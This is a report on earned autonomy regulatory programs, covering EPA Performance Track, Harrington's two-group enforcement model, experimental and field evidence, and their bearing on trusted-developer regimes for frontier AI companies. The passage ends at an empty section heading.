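# Earned autonomy programs and whether trusted-developer regimes suit frontier AI

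## What earned autonomy means

In an earned autonomy program, a regulator reduces its checks on a company that has shown good safety practice. Suppose inspectors visit a paint factory every spring and for five years find nothing seriously wrong. The owner applies to join the program. Officials review the factory's injury figures and its procedures for storing solvents, find them satisfactory, and end the yearly inspections. The factory still reports its injuries, and inspectors still come if a worker complains or a drum catches fire. If the injury figures worsen, the yearly inspections resume. The owner has fewer interruptions, and the regulator can send an inspector to another factory instead.

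US agencies have struck this kind of bargain in workplace safety (the Voluntary Protection Programs of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, or OSHA, since 1982), in pollution control (the Environmental Protection Agency's Performance Track, 2000 to 2009) and in medical software (a Food and Drug Administration precertification pilot, 2017 to 2022). Some writers on AI policy want something similar for the companies that build the most capable AI models. This report calls an earned autonomy program for AI developers a trusted-developer regime. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) proposes that private bodies under government oversight certify developers who opt in, and that certified developers gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

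### The four parts

Every such program has an entry test, some regulatory relief, continued monitoring and a way to remove members.

The entry test is what a company must show before it receives lighter oversight. The evidence usually combines the company's record (violations, injuries, spills) with its management system, meaning its documented procedures for finding, controlling and reviewing risks. Where accidents are rare, a careless firm can go for years without one, so a clean record may reflect luck. Auditors can check procedures at any time, but a firm can write good procedures and ignore them. Performance Track asked for both a good record and a management system, as Coglianese and Nash describe in *Promoting Self-Governance via Public Recognition*.

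The company gains regulatory relief. Often this means fewer routine inspections, which an agency schedules without a complaint, an accident or a suspected violation. It can also mean less paperwork, faster review or protection from lawsuits. Relief separates these programs from award schemes. Coglianese and Nash (2008), in *Government Clubs*, describe one such scheme, EPA's 33/50 program of the 1990s. A company could join by writing a short letter promising to cut its releases of at least one of seventeen toxic chemicals by any amount it chose. It received a certificate signed by the head of the agency, but its legal obligations did not change. Coglianese and Nash also compared EPA's voluntary programs and found that the agency screened applicants more strictly when it offered them more. They attribute this to the political risk an agency takes when it rewards firms it has to police.

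Monitoring continues after a company joins the program because the entry test captures it at only one moment, and managers leave and owners cut budgets. Some of this monitoring is baseline oversight, the checks that continue for every company however good its record. The rest is specific to the program, typically yearly reports and an occasional visit. Routine inspections are one of the main ways a regulator learns how a company is doing, so every program that cuts them also loses some of the evidence that would show the relief had become a mistake.

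Removing members is the part of an earned autonomy program that is easiest to neglect. If members never lose their status, they only have to earn autonomy once. But an agency that has publicly praised a company has some reason not to expel it, because doing so would reflect badly on the agency's own judgment.

### Why regulators and companies want it

Regulators' first reason for granting earned autonomy is that they have too few inspectors. In the United States, 1,651 federal and state inspectors cover 12 million workplaces, more than 7,000 each, according to a report by the AFL-CIO, the American trade-union federation, summarized in EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*. Federal OSHA has enough inspectors to visit each workplace once every 191 years, compared with once every 84 years in 1991. When visits are this scarce, using them on well-run sites looks wasteful.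 EPA officials made this argument for Performance Track, saying that inspectors could shift their attention from the top performers to the weakest.

The AFL-CIO uses the same numbers to argue that there are too few inspectors to deter anyone, which is also a reasonable reading. The numbers also weaken the case for earned autonomy in one respect, because a company that expects a routine inspection once in several generations gains almost nothing from an exemption. An exemption helps mainly in the trades that inspectors do visit.

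A second reason is that companies know their own hazards better than outsiders do. The people who run a plant know about problems, such as a sticking valve, that an inspector could miss while checking the site against written rules for a day. The written rules also have gaps. Coglianese and Nash note that many hazardous chemicals in American workplaces remain unregulated, and that Congress passed almost no new environmental legislation after the early 1990s. A program that asks members to address hazards the law does not cover can bring about improvements the agency has no power to order.

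Daniel Fiorino, who ran Performance Track for many years, called it the program's "core premise" that facilities with strong records and sound management systems "do not require the same level of regulatory oversight as others". This premise requires both that the agency can identify the strong facilities and that they stay strong once oversight drops, and a program can fail if either is untrue.

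Companies join these programs to save staff time on inspections and reports, and they may get a permit sooner. They also like the recognition. EPA gave them plaques for the office, flags to fly outside the plant and meetings with senior officials.

Only some of this applies to AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten companies in the United States that build the most advanced systems, so a regulator would probably have time to inspect them all. They say government lacks technical expertise. The case for a trusted-developer regime therefore rests mostly on the second reason, that a company knows its own hazards better than the regulator does. The same gap in knowledge makes it harder for officials to judge which companies deserve trust.

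### Where the phrase comes from

The American programs with private companies are older than the term "earned autonomy", which comes from English public services under the Labour government that took office in 1997. The schools white paper *Excellence in Schools* (1997) already listed the principle that "Intervention will be in inverse proportion to success". 6 and Peck (2004; 6 is a surname) trace the idea to a 1996 publication, when Labour was still in opposition. In their account, it resolved a conflict in Labour's policy. Ministers had introduced many targets, standards and inspectorates, but they also wanted to hand power to local bodies. Earned autonomy let them do both by granting freedom from central control to local bodies that met central targets.

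The phrase was in official use by July 2000, when the Department of Health's *The NHS Plan* (2000) promised "a new system of earned autonomy" for the National Health Service. The plan included all four parts. Officials would rate every health body each year as green, yellow or red, and an independent inspectorate would verify the ratings. To be green, a body had to meet all the core national targets and score in the top quarter on a wider set of measures. Green bodies would get lighter monitoring, less frequent inspection and automatic access to a performance fund. The inspectorate would still visit all bodies, normally every four years, or every two years for those rated red. Because the ratings were annual, a body could lose its green status at the next rating.

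*UK Government action to improve performance in English NHS hospitals* reported that the first published ratings used stars instead of colors and came with ten "key freedoms" for the best hospital trusts, including fewer inspections. One hospital then went from no stars to three and back to none within two years. 6 and Peck conclude that government can take autonomy away as readily as it grants it. The episode may equally mean that the ratings were a poor measure of how well the hospital was run, which is a more serious problem for an entry test. 6 and Peck also point out that requiring good performance before granting freedom makes sense only if the weight of regulation is not itself what holds performance down, and some hospitals and councils thought it was.

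Parliament wrote earned autonomy for schools into sections 6 to 10 of the Education Act 2002, but the scheme stalled. By July 2003, ministers were already looking for ways to extend freedoms beyond the two areas the Act covered (Hansard, 2003). That September, the minister David Miliband told the Commons that the government was not operating the scheme, and pointed to steps that gave schools more autonomy generally (Hansard, 2003). Earned autonomy lasted longer in hospitals, in the form of foundation trusts with greater formal independence. The recent NHS ten-year plan revives the phrase. In *An informed decision?*, a comment on the plan, Exworthy recalls that few foundation trusts made full use of their freedom. They faced higher risks, had limited capacity and were still influenced by the center.

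### What it is easily confused with

Risk-based inspection is the practice most similar to earned autonomy. A regulator ranks sites by how dangerous they are and how badly their owners run them, then sends inspectors to the highest-ranked sites. As under earned autonomy, a well-run factory gets fewer inspections. But its owner hasn't applied for this treatment or been promised it, and the regulator can change the ranking without telling anyone. The NHS scheme fell between the two, because officials rated every body whether or not it asked, but published the ratings and attached specific freedoms to them.

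Self-regulation leaves the government out. Companies adopt a private standard such as ISO 14001, which sets requirements for environmental management systems, and hope that investors, employees and officials think better of them. Coglianese and Nash point out in *Government Clubs* that private schemes can offer only reputation, because only a government can lift its own requirements. Yet in 2008 ISO 14001 had about ten times as many American members as the government's Performance Track program, which had similar requirements. They attribute this to regulatory relief that was too small, for most firms, to outweigh the extra demands that came with it.

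Earned autonomy makes a government check less frequent or removes it, whereas delegation keeps the check but has someone else perform it. For example, an aircraft maker's own engineers might sign a certificate on the government's behalf. The same company can receive both. *The NHS Plan* combined them, as green health authorities were to take over some of the regional offices' work of supervising other local bodies.

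Licensing decides whether a company may operate, and every company in the trade needs a license. Earned autonomy changes how closely the regulator watches companies that already have permission to operate. A government can do both by licensing every company and inspecting some of them less.

In a regulatory sandbox, the regulator relaxes certain rules for a limited time so that a company can try something new, usually under close supervision. Unlike in an earned autonomy program, the company gets this relief before it has a track record, partly so that it can build one.

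### Judging the product and judging the organization

Earned autonomy depends on judging an organization rather than each thing it makes. The regulator agrees not to examine some future batch, site or release, and its only reason is confidence in the people and procedures behind it. For example, approving a drug based on its trial results covers only that drug, while the conclusions from an audit of the company's laboratories, staff and procedures are supposed to hold for drugs it has not yet invented.

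Judging an organization is harder than testing a product, and the judgment is harder to prove wrong. A product test applies to a specific product, and others can repeat the result. An organization can pass an audit and lose its best safety engineers a month later. But a product test goes out of date whenever the product changes, which for software may be every week.

The choice matters a great deal for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating those companies rather than particular models. Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, on the theory that more training means more capability and so more danger. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which improved by "thinking" longer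 before it answered, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many leading models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Even counting the operations is contentious. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to include the computing that generates artificial training data, or a training run that fails and restarts from an earlier point, and companies would have an incentive to arrange their accounts to stay just under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that annual spending on AI research is easier to measure and identifies the companies that matter.

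Whom a law covers is a separate question from what officials examine once it applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists four possible bases for coverage: properties of the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of the model, the model's own properties (such as its score on a test of finding software flaws), and the model's impact (such as how many commercial users it has). SB 1047 used a property of the model to decide who was covered, but then required a safety plan from the developer, which is evidence about an organization. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have regulators examine the company's activities as a whole, including matters that no test of a model could reveal, such as whether it watches for sabotage by insiders. None of this is an argument for trusting developers, and Ball and Ramakrishnan say explicitly that their structure is compatible with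 strict requirements as well as light ones. A trusted-developer regime goes further by treating some companies more lightly than others because of what the examination found.

The evidence for that step would probably start with the developer's safety framework, which is its published account of the risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of risk. Companies first wrote these frameworks voluntarily, and three US states now have statutes on them, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the advocacy group ARI.

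In pre-release review, by contrast, the government checks the product by testing an AI model before its public release. An executive order of June 2, 2026 asks American developers to share certain new models with the federal government up to 30 days before other partners get access, as the law firm McDermott explains in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance, and another law firm, Pillsbury, stresses this point. ARI, however, says the administration regularly prevents releases on criteria it does not specify. Voluntary or not, the review takes up a developer's time with every new model it covers, so it is an obvious check for a trusted developer to ask to shorten or skip.

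## How fewer inspections can raise compliance

Cutting inspections for firms with good records can raise compliance across an industry, even though it would seem to weaken those firms' reasons to obey the rules. The economist Winston Harrington showed this in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1988). In his model, firms comply to earn a lighter regime and to avoid losing it. He built the model to explain a puzzle about EPA enforcement. As *Regulatory dealing revisiting the Harrington paradox* describes it, firms comply much of the time even though EPA rarely pursues the violators it finds and the penalties it does impose are small compared with the cost of complying. The law often caps fines, so regulators cannot always raise them to get more compliance. Many US states limit the fine for an environmental violation to about $5,000 a day, according to *An Experimental Study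 of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006).

### Two groups of firms

In Harrington's model, the regulator sorts firms into a trusted group, which inspectors seldom visit, and a watched group, which they visit often. A trusted firm caught in a violation pays a fine and moves to the watched group. A watched firm that passes an inspection moves back, either with certainty or with probability u. Firms that aren't inspected stay in their group. This is a minimal earned autonomy program, with a clean inspection as the entry test and automatic removal for violations, except that firms don't have to apply.

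In each period a firm either complies, at a cost c, or violates and risks a fine F. The chance of an inspection is p₁ in the trusted group and p₂ in the watched group. The discount factor β is the weight a firm gives to next period's costs relative to this period's. Take a firm that violates while trusted and complies while watched. Its expected costs from now on, starting in the trusted group (V₁) or the watched group (V₂), are:

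V₁ = p₁F + β[p₁V₂ + (1 − p₁)V₁]

V₂ = c + β[p₂uV₁ + (1 − p₂u)V₂]

The first term on each line is this period's cost, and the bracket covers where the firm will be next period. Subtracting one line from the other gives the value of trusted status:

V₂ − V₁ = (c − p₁F) / [1 − β(1 − p₁ − p₂u)]

### A worked example

Suppose compliance costs a firm 10 per period, the fine is 20 and the discount factor is 0.95. If the regulator inspects every firm with probability 0.2, the expected fine is 4, so no firm complies. To get firms to comply, the regulator would have to raise the probability to 0.5, where the expected fine equals the cost of compliance.

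If the regulator now splits the firms, inspecting trusted ones with probability 0.1 and watched ones with probability 0.4, and every clean inspection returns a watched firm to the trusted group (u = 1), the expected fines are 2 and 8. Both are below the compliance cost of 10, so a firm in either group would violate if it considered only the current period. But the equations give V₁ = 68.95 and V₂ = 84.19, which makes trusted status worth 15.24. A watched firm that complies pays 2 more than the expected fine and gets a 40% chance of moving up next period. That chance is worth 0.4 × 0.95 × 15.24, or 5.79, so the firm complies. Economists call this effect leverage. With these numbers, a watched firm would comply even if compliance cost 23, almost three times the expected fine.

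Over time, 80% of firms end up in the trusted group and 20% in the watched group. In each period, inspectors catch a tenth of the trusted firms and clear four tenths of the watched firms. Each of these is 8% of all firms, so the groups stay the same size. The average inspection rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16, a fifth lower than before, while compliance has risen from zero to 20% of firms.

Uniform inspection is a weak baseline, though. A regulator could instead choose a fixed 32% of firms, inspect each with probability 0.5, and never inspect the rest. The average inspection rate would still be 0.16, and about 32% of firms would comply. Harrington's scheme beats this fixed list only if the regulator chooses its probabilities well. With inspection probabilities of 0.05 and 0.36 and a 14% chance of return after a clean inspection, half the firms comply at an average inspection rate of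 about 0.20, whereas a fixed list would need a rate of 0.25 for the same compliance.

### The trusted firms are the ones that cheat

In the worked example, the watched firms all comply, while the trusted firms, 80% of the total, all break the rules, for ten periods on average before an inspector catches them. Cason and Gangadharan call it ironic that the "good guys" can risk cheating. Trusted status in this model is evidence that a firm complied when inspectors visited often, but poor evidence about what it is doing now.

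A trusted firm that violates saves 10 but runs a 10% risk of paying 20 and losing its status, an expected cost of 3.45. Raising fines in the watched group cannot make firms comply in both groups. A firm that always complies pays 10 per period in either group, so demotion costs it nothing. Only the fine in the trusted group can deter it from violating there, and the expected fine must be at least the cost of compliance (p₁F ≥ c).

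In the example, the regulator could meet this condition by raising the fine for trusted firms from 20 to 100, if the law allowed it. It could also inspect them with probability 0.5, but uniform inspection already required that rate, so there would be no savings. Or the cost of compliance could fall from 10 to 2. Maxwell and Decker, whose model Toffel and Short (2008) describe in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, rely on something like this third option. The regulator offers fewer inspections, and the firm responds by investing in maintenance or internal audits, which improves its compliance. Toffel and Short object that the model assumes the regulator can observe the investment perfectly, when the hard part is telling serious firms from insincere or incompetent ones.

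An extension of Harrington's model could add a burden on every firm in the watched group, even one that obeys every rule, because inspections take up staff time and permits arrive late. An honest firm would then have something to lose from demotion. In the example, this burden would have to reach about 36 per period, more than three times the cost of complying, before trusted firms would behave. If a clean inspection gave only a one-in-ten chance of return, so that demotion lasted 25 periods on average instead of two and a half, a burden of 7.4 would be enough. So a regulator that wants trusted firms to comply needs to offer them worthwhile relief and be slow to restore it after demotion. Coglianese and Nash's judgment that the relief in Performance Track was too small for most firms therefore raises a concern about safety as well as recruitment.

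### What the model takes for granted

Harrington's scheme works only if inspectors can recognize a violation when they visit. Cason and Gangadharan think the two-group version doesn't need perfect inspection, but large errors make it fail. If inspectors in the worked example missed half the violations during their visits, a watched firm could often return to the trusted group without complying, and no firm in either group would comply.

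The model also counts violations regardless of how much damage each one does. Long periods of undetected cheating may be tolerable if the violation is a late report or a leak that someone can clean up, but not if one violation can cause a disaster. This is a central difficulty in applying the idea to AI.

The result also depends on the game repeating. A watched firm complies now to get lighter treatment later, so a firm that expects to close the plant or badly needs cash this quarter has little reason to comply. In the example, watched firms stop complying if the discount factor drops below about 0.48.

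Finally, the regulator has to carry out demotions. If it never does, each watched firm complies only until it passes an inspection and joins the trusted group, then violates from then on, and compliance eventually falls to zero. This is a real danger because agencies are reluctant to expel members they have praised.

### Laboratory tests

Field data are a poor test of the model because nobody knows what uninspected firms are doing. Cason and Gangadharan instead tested it in a laboratory, where 114 Purdue University undergraduates played firms for money. Each chose 61 times whether to comply or violate. Participants in the trusted group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50 experimental dollars, while those in the watched group faced a 50% chance and a fine of 300. The experimenters varied the cost of compliance and the chance of returning to the trusted group after a clean inspection.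 After each period, the sequence had a 90% chance of continuing, which serves as a discount factor of 0.9.

| Cost of compliance | Chance of return | Violations when trusted | Violations when watched | Predicted choice when watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.9 | 17% | 15% | Comply |
| 100 | 0.9 | 83% | 18% | Comply |
| 100 | 0.1 | 73% | 22% | Comply |
| 200 | 0.9 | 89% | 37% | Comply |
| 200 | 0.1 | 86% | 49% | Violate |
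| 375 | 0.9 | 93% | 64% | Violate |
| 375 | 0.1 | 90% | 81% | Violate |

The clearest test of leverage is when complying costs 200, which is more than the expected fine of 150 in the watched group. Participants in that group complied in 63% of their choices when a clean inspection gave a 90% chance of promotion, and in 51% when the chance was 10%. The better prospect of promotion increased compliance by 12 percentage points, whereas the model predicts a jump from no compliance to full compliance.

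The uncomfortable prediction, that trusted firms would violate, held up better. Participants in the trusted group violated between 73% and 93% of the time in treatments where the model predicted violations. The exception was the treatment with a compliance cost of 7, where 83% of their choices were to comply. It was the only treatment in which the expected fine for trusted firms (10) exceeded the compliance cost.

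Cason and Gangadharan compared their results with a similar experiment that Clark, Friesen and Muller published in 2004. Compliance in the 2004 experiment was 12% in the trusted group and 75% in the watched group, compared with 11% and 63% in the most similar treatment of the later one. Clark and colleagues also tested Friesen's rule, under which inspectors never visit the trusted group and firms move out of it at random. If trusted firms are going to violate anyway, inspecting them does little except refill the watched group, which random selection can do without inspections. Friesen's rule needed slightly fewer inspections, while Harrington's did well on compliance per inspection.

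Cason and Gangadharan explain the gap between theory and behavior with a model in which people make mistakes, but fewer when those mistakes cost them more. The model predicted every violation rate to within 14 percentage points, and adding risk aversion did not improve the explanation. This is a problem for a regulator trying to save money, because the cheapest version of Harrington's scheme gives watched firms barely enough reason to comply, and Cason and Gangadharan expect about half of firms in that position to violate. The settings that beat the fixed list above have this weakness, since firms there gain less than 0.2 per period by complying rather than violating.

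Students playing for about $13 may not behave as chemical companies do, but field studies offer some support. Helland found that American pulp and paper mills caught in a violation were inspected more often for one or two quarters, which is roughly how regulators act in the model. Eckert found that inspections of Canadian petroleum storage sites deterred later violations, though only slightly.

### Companies that reported themselves

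The best field evidence on whether lighter oversight goes to firms that deserve it comes from EPA's Audit Policy. Since 1995 the agency has reduced or waived penalties for companies that find a violation through their own audits, report it promptly and fix it. EPA did not promise these companies fewer inspections, and some staff told Toffel and Short that a disclosure made them suspect other problems.

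Toffel and Short compared 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with similar facilities that had not, in a matched sample of 19,986. Each match was in the same industry and had the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two years before the disclosure. The researchers then tracked both groups for up to five years, recording inspections under the Clean Air Act and accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank.

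After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer accidental releases than the comparison group and received 17% fewer inspections. Nearly all of this came from facilities with no recent violations or enforcement actions, whose releases and inspections each fell by 23%. Toffel and Short found no significant change in either among facilities with recent violations or enforcement actions. The journal version of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short 2011) concludes that the reduction in inspections was warranted.

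That conclusion seems fair, but the evidence has limits. Matching facilities on past record cannot rule out that those that disclosed already had better managers or had just hired some. Facilities also report their own accidental releases. And a 17% cut in inspections is much smaller than a full exemption, so the study doesn't show what these plants would have done without inspections.

Results differ across studies of the same policy. Stafford (2007), in *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*, also found that disclosure led to fewer inspections, but facilities with good records gained less than those with poor ones, the reverse of Toffel and Short's pattern. Findings also differ on what prompts companies to disclose. Earlier work that Toffel and Short cite found more disclosure among recently scrutinized facilities. *Corporate self policing and the environment* compared 551 companies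 that disclosed with 551 that regulators had caught, and found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. The comparison group may explain this, since companies that regulators have caught tend to have been inspected often.

### Who joins and why firms comply

Harrington's regulator assigns firms to groups, but real programs mostly rely on firms to apply. This can lead to adverse selection, where a program attracts the firms that gain most from joining, which may not be the safest. In the worked example, the firms most tempted to cheat gain the most. A firm that can comply at a cost of 1 does so in both groups, so trusted status is worth nothing to it. The status is worth about 15 to a firm with a cost of 10, and 34 to one with a cost of 20. A firm with a cost of 30 never complies in either group, and it would pay 41 for the lighter inspection. Harrington's original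 analysis leaves this out. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted: a reconsideration under asymmetric information*, points out that Harrington's results depend heavily on all firms being identical and their costs being known, and may not hold without those assumptions.

The usual remedy is an entry test that a bad firm would find too burdensome to pass. Toffel and Short take this idea from the legal scholar Eric Posner's work on signals, and they think most voluntary environmental programs lack such a test because agencies make joining so easy. EPA's WasteWise program required little more than a short online form. Admitting to a violation should be a better signal, since it invites attention that a firm with worse things to hide would rather avoid. But firms can choose what to admit. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big field, small potatoes*, compared disclosed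 violations with the ones EPA found by ordinary enforcement and concluded that the typical disclosure was relatively minor. More than 90% concerned reporting or recordkeeping, and a company that admits to filing a form late reveals little about the state of its storage tanks. A firm's past record may be a more useful screen. Performance Track screened applicants this way, though that alone doesn't show which firms actually joined.

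In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue that cost, the focus of the adverse selection argument, is only one reason firms comply. Some managers calculate, but many want to obey the law, and the same manager may do both on different days. A regulator that opens with threats can turn willing firms into grudging ones. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommend starting with persuasion and moving up a pyramid of penalties, from warnings through fines to the loss of a license, only when a firm fails to cooperate. The severe penalties are meant to make persuasion work. When the firm starts cooperating again, the regulator moves back down.

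Ayres and Braithwaite's approach looks like Harrington's scheme, since both reward good behavior with lighter oversight. But in Harrington's model a trusted firm cheats because inspectors seldom come, while Ayres and Braithwaite expect many firms to respond to trust by complying. The experiments favor Harrington, although they were unlikely to find much else, because they paid participants in cash and left out the influence of colleagues, neighbors and professional pride. Even so, Cason and Gangadharan's participants, who had to choose an option labeled "violate" to break the rules, behaved much like Clark and colleagues' participants, who chose between "Option A" and "Option B". The Audit Policy results lean toward Ayres and Braithwaite's view, at least for firms with clean records, which had fewer accidents while receiving fewer inspections.

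A later study by the same two researchers, described in *Virtue or Else* in Stanford Social Innovation Review, suggests how both could be partly right. It found that firms kept their promises to police themselves mainly when regulators were watching, and that threats of punishment mattered less. If so, being friendly to a trusted firm is probably less risky for a regulator than ending its visits.

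## EPA Performance Track, 2000 to 2009

EPA was friendlier to members of Performance Track and inspected them less often. It launched the program on June 26, 2000, in the last year of the Clinton administration, and ended it on May 14, 2009, four months into the Obama administration (EPA, *Notice To Terminate the National Environmental Performance Track Program*, 2009). While the program ran, EPA called it its flagship voluntary program and described the members as top environmental performers.

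Coglianese and Nash (2014), in *Performance Track's Postmortem*, found no evidence that the program's members were strong performers, or that the program brought the large environmental gains EPA claimed. Their research, which EPA partly funded, did not show that members were poor performers either. EPA had never collected the data needed to settle the question.

### The plan to reward leaders

In a 1999 report, *Aiming for Excellence*, EPA described the performance of American facilities as a bell curve, in which a few leaders went well beyond the law, most facilities met their legal duties and did little more, and some fell short. Rewarding the leaders was meant to free inspectors to focus on the facilities that fell short, and to raise performance overall by encouraging ordinary facilities to improve so they could join the leaders.

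EPA had already tried two small programs of this kind. The Environmental Leadership Program accepted 12 facilities in 1995 and wound down within about two years. StarTrack, a project of the agency's New England office, required annual audits, which an outsider had to observe and certify every third year. The office wrote to 1,300 potential members, but by 1999 only 15 facilities had joined, and their managers complained about the cost. The national program, which EPA modeled on OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, had a simpler design and was cheaper to join.

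Officials had also hoped that StarTrack would teach them what a top performer was. Ira Leighton, who oversaw it, said EPA knew how to define bad performance, but that people at the agency would give ten different views of good performance. EPA opened Performance Track before resolving this. It planned a second, more demanding tier, but could not work out what to require of its members. Some officials also worried that a higher tier would imply that existing members were not top performers. The agency dropped the idea, which left it with no way to offer greater benefits to better performers.

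### Admission on paper

A facility had to meet four criteria:

- **Management system.** It needed an audited system for managing its effects on the environment.
- **Compliance.** It could have no criminal conviction or guilty plea under environmental law in the past five years, and no significant civil violation in the past three.
- **Commitments beyond the law.** It had to show past improvement on at least two environmental measures and commit to at least four future improvements. Facilities with fewer than 50 employees needed half as many.
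- **Community outreach.** It had to explain how it kept its neighbors informed and responded to their concerns.

Facilities picked measures from EPA's categories, such as water use, air emissions or noise, and set their own targets. EPA said the commitments should be "significant" but did not say how ambitious they had to be.

Applicants filled in a 29-page form, and a senior manager signed a statement that the facility was in full compliance. A contractor checked the form for gaps and errors. EPA staff searched the agency's enforcement databases and asked its enforcement office and the Justice Department about other problems, but nobody visited the site. When an application fell short, officials often coached the facility until it passed. Over the life of the program, EPA accepted 783 of 1,044 applications, or 75%. Compliance problems were the most common recorded reason for failure, at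 31%, but EPA's database had no reason listed for 35% of the failed applications.

The compliance check used evidence that did not come from the applicant, but the check on management systems relied on what facilities wrote about themselves and missed many weak ones. EPA made about 250 visits to members after admitting them, covering fewer than a third of the facilities it ever accepted. Of the 24 facilities it visited in 2003, 15 had substandard management systems. At the time, a facility could audit its own system. EPA asked facilities with poor systems to withdraw, and in 2004 it began to require an independent audit, much as StarTrack had. Coglianese and Nash report that problems with management systems then declined, although they note that some academic research casts doubt on whether outside certification makes much difference to environmental results.

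### What members gained

The best-known relief was that EPA gave members low priority for routine inspections. Members were not fully exempt, and three of the five that Coglianese and Nash studied closely were inspected in 2003 or 2004. States also handle much of the day-to-day enforcement of environmental law, and by September 2006 only 15 had agreed to give members the same low priority, some with conditions. EPA's rules discouraged the others, because the agency judged state regulators partly by how many inspections they carried out.

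Members could also file some Clean Air Act reports less often and in less detail. Those that produced large quantities of hazardous waste could keep it on site for twice the normal period, and in some cases three times. From 2006, members could apply to check certain hazardous waste tanks once a month instead of every day or week. EPA also offered faster renewal of water permits.

The waste rules carried a more direct risk than fewer inspections did. A plant that inspectors rarely visit may still store its waste safely, but longer storage means more waste on site, and monthly checks give a leak more time to spread. EPA justified the rules by saying that a member's management system would prevent and detect leaks. The 2003 visits had shown how wrong that assumption could be, though independent audits were in place by 2006.

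EPA's special treatment of members was worth little money. In 2004, the agency estimated that it would save them about $700,000 in total over three years. Coglianese and Nash put the savings at about $1,350 per facility per year, but dividing the total among the roughly 300 members at the time gives less than $800 per member per year. On either figure, applying could easily cost more than the savings. When EPA surveyed members in 2006, regulatory relief came last among twelve possible reasons for joining.

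### Renewal, removal and the membership

Members wrote their own annual reports to EPA and had to reapply every three years with new commitments. EPA's staff handbook described audit results and progress toward commitments as matters to monitor but "not necessarily to follow up on".

Of the 783 facilities EPA admitted, 154 left voluntarily and 82 either left at the agency's request or failed to win renewal, leaving 547 at the end. The loss of those 82, roughly one member in ten, suggests that EPA was more willing to remove members than its public praise for them might imply. But its most common reason was a missing annual report, followed by a deficient management system. Some facilities also lost their place because of violations or problems with commitments. A member that filed on time and made some progress on its goals was unlikely to be removed.

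Performance Track offered relief from regulation, yet in 2005 only 47% of its members held a major permit for air, water or hazardous waste. By the end of the program, five organizations accounted for 142 of the 547 members. They included the US Postal Service, the largest, with 37 post offices; Johnson & Johnson, with 36 facilities; and Forever Resorts, a holiday company, with 28. One of the program's main purposes was to free inspectors' time for visits to dangerous plants, but inspecting post offices less often frees almost none. EPA officials wanted the program to grow, and such members increased the member count.

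The program's 547 facilities were less than 0.1% of the roughly 700,000 with environmental permits. There is also little sign that it led other facilities to improve. Few can have done so in the hope of joining, because when Coglianese and Nash surveyed facilities in four industries, 52% of respondents outside the program had never heard of it and another 26% knew only a little about it.

### Did members perform better?

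EPA based its case for the program on members' own reports. In its final progress report, it credited them with saving 2.87 billion gallons of water, cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 366,948 metric tons and eliminating 68,146 tons of hazardous waste. These totals have no comparison group, so they cannot show what the same facilities would have done outside the program. About 86% of the commitments in one annual report concerned waste, energy, water, materials or air emissions. Improvements in these areas, except perhaps air emissions, often save a company money, so many facilities outside the program had the same reason to make them.

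John Walke of the Natural Resources Defense Council raised this objection in a letter to EPA in November 2005. Two months later, the Environmental Integrity Project, which campaigns for stronger enforcement, and about 30 other groups wrote in support. They added that 14 members appeared to have violated federal environmental law at least six times in the previous twelve quarters. The entry test also looked back three years for civil violations, so either EPA had not considered these violations significant, or it had missed them, or they came after the facilities joined.

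The Environmental Integrity Project also reported that some manufacturers were releasing more toxic pollution than before they became members. EPA attributed only some of the increases to higher production and changes in how plants estimated their releases. This is a fair point about how well a plant is run, since a factory that doubles its output and raises its pollution by half has become cleaner per unit. But it is a weaker defense of lighter oversight, because the extra pollution reaches the neighbors whatever its cause, and a plant that is releasing more would seem to need at least as much inspection as before.

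#### The Inspector General's sample

EPA's internal watchdog published its own evaluation in March 2007. In *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007), the Office of Inspector General concluded that the program lacked clear plans connecting its activities to its goals, and lacked measures that would show whether it achieved them. It drew a random sample of 40 members, though it could not assess every facility on every question. Coglianese and Nash give the main results:

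| Question | Facilities assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the member meet all its commitments in a three-year cycle? | 30 | 2 did |
| Were its toxic releases below its industry's average? | 27 | 22 were |
| Was its compliance record better than its industry's average? | 35 | 22 were |

EPA objected to the finding that 28 of 30 facilities fell short on at least one commitment. It said many commitments were "stretch goals" that it never expected facilities to meet in full, and pointed out that the facilities had met more than half of their individual commitments. The finding sounds worse than it is, because missing some commitments is compatible with meeting more than half of them. A facility with four commitments and an even chance of meeting each one will meet all four about one time in sixteen, or roughly two facilities in 30.

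However, the reply also weakens EPA's case, because commitments of unknown difficulty are poor evidence for or against a facility. The agency never said how ambitious a commitment had to be, so nobody could tell a member that missed a hard target from one that neglected an easy one. Some of the targets that members met may likewise have been improvements they had already planned.

EPA also complained of errors in the draft report. The compliance data for one facility were wrong, and another had misreported its toxic releases. Even if correcting these errors moved both facilities from worse than their industry average to better, 12 of the 35 would still have worse compliance records than average, and 4 of the 27 would still have higher toxic releases than average.

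The EPA welcomed the comparison with industry averages as confirmation that members led their peers. This overstated the result, because a facility can be better than average without being a top performer, and the Inspector General did not say by how much members beat the average. A few very large polluters can also raise an industry's average so far that most of its plants fall below it. The most worrying finding for a program that reduced inspections is that 13 of the 35 facilities (37%) had worse compliance records than their industry's average.

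#### Toxic releases and health risk

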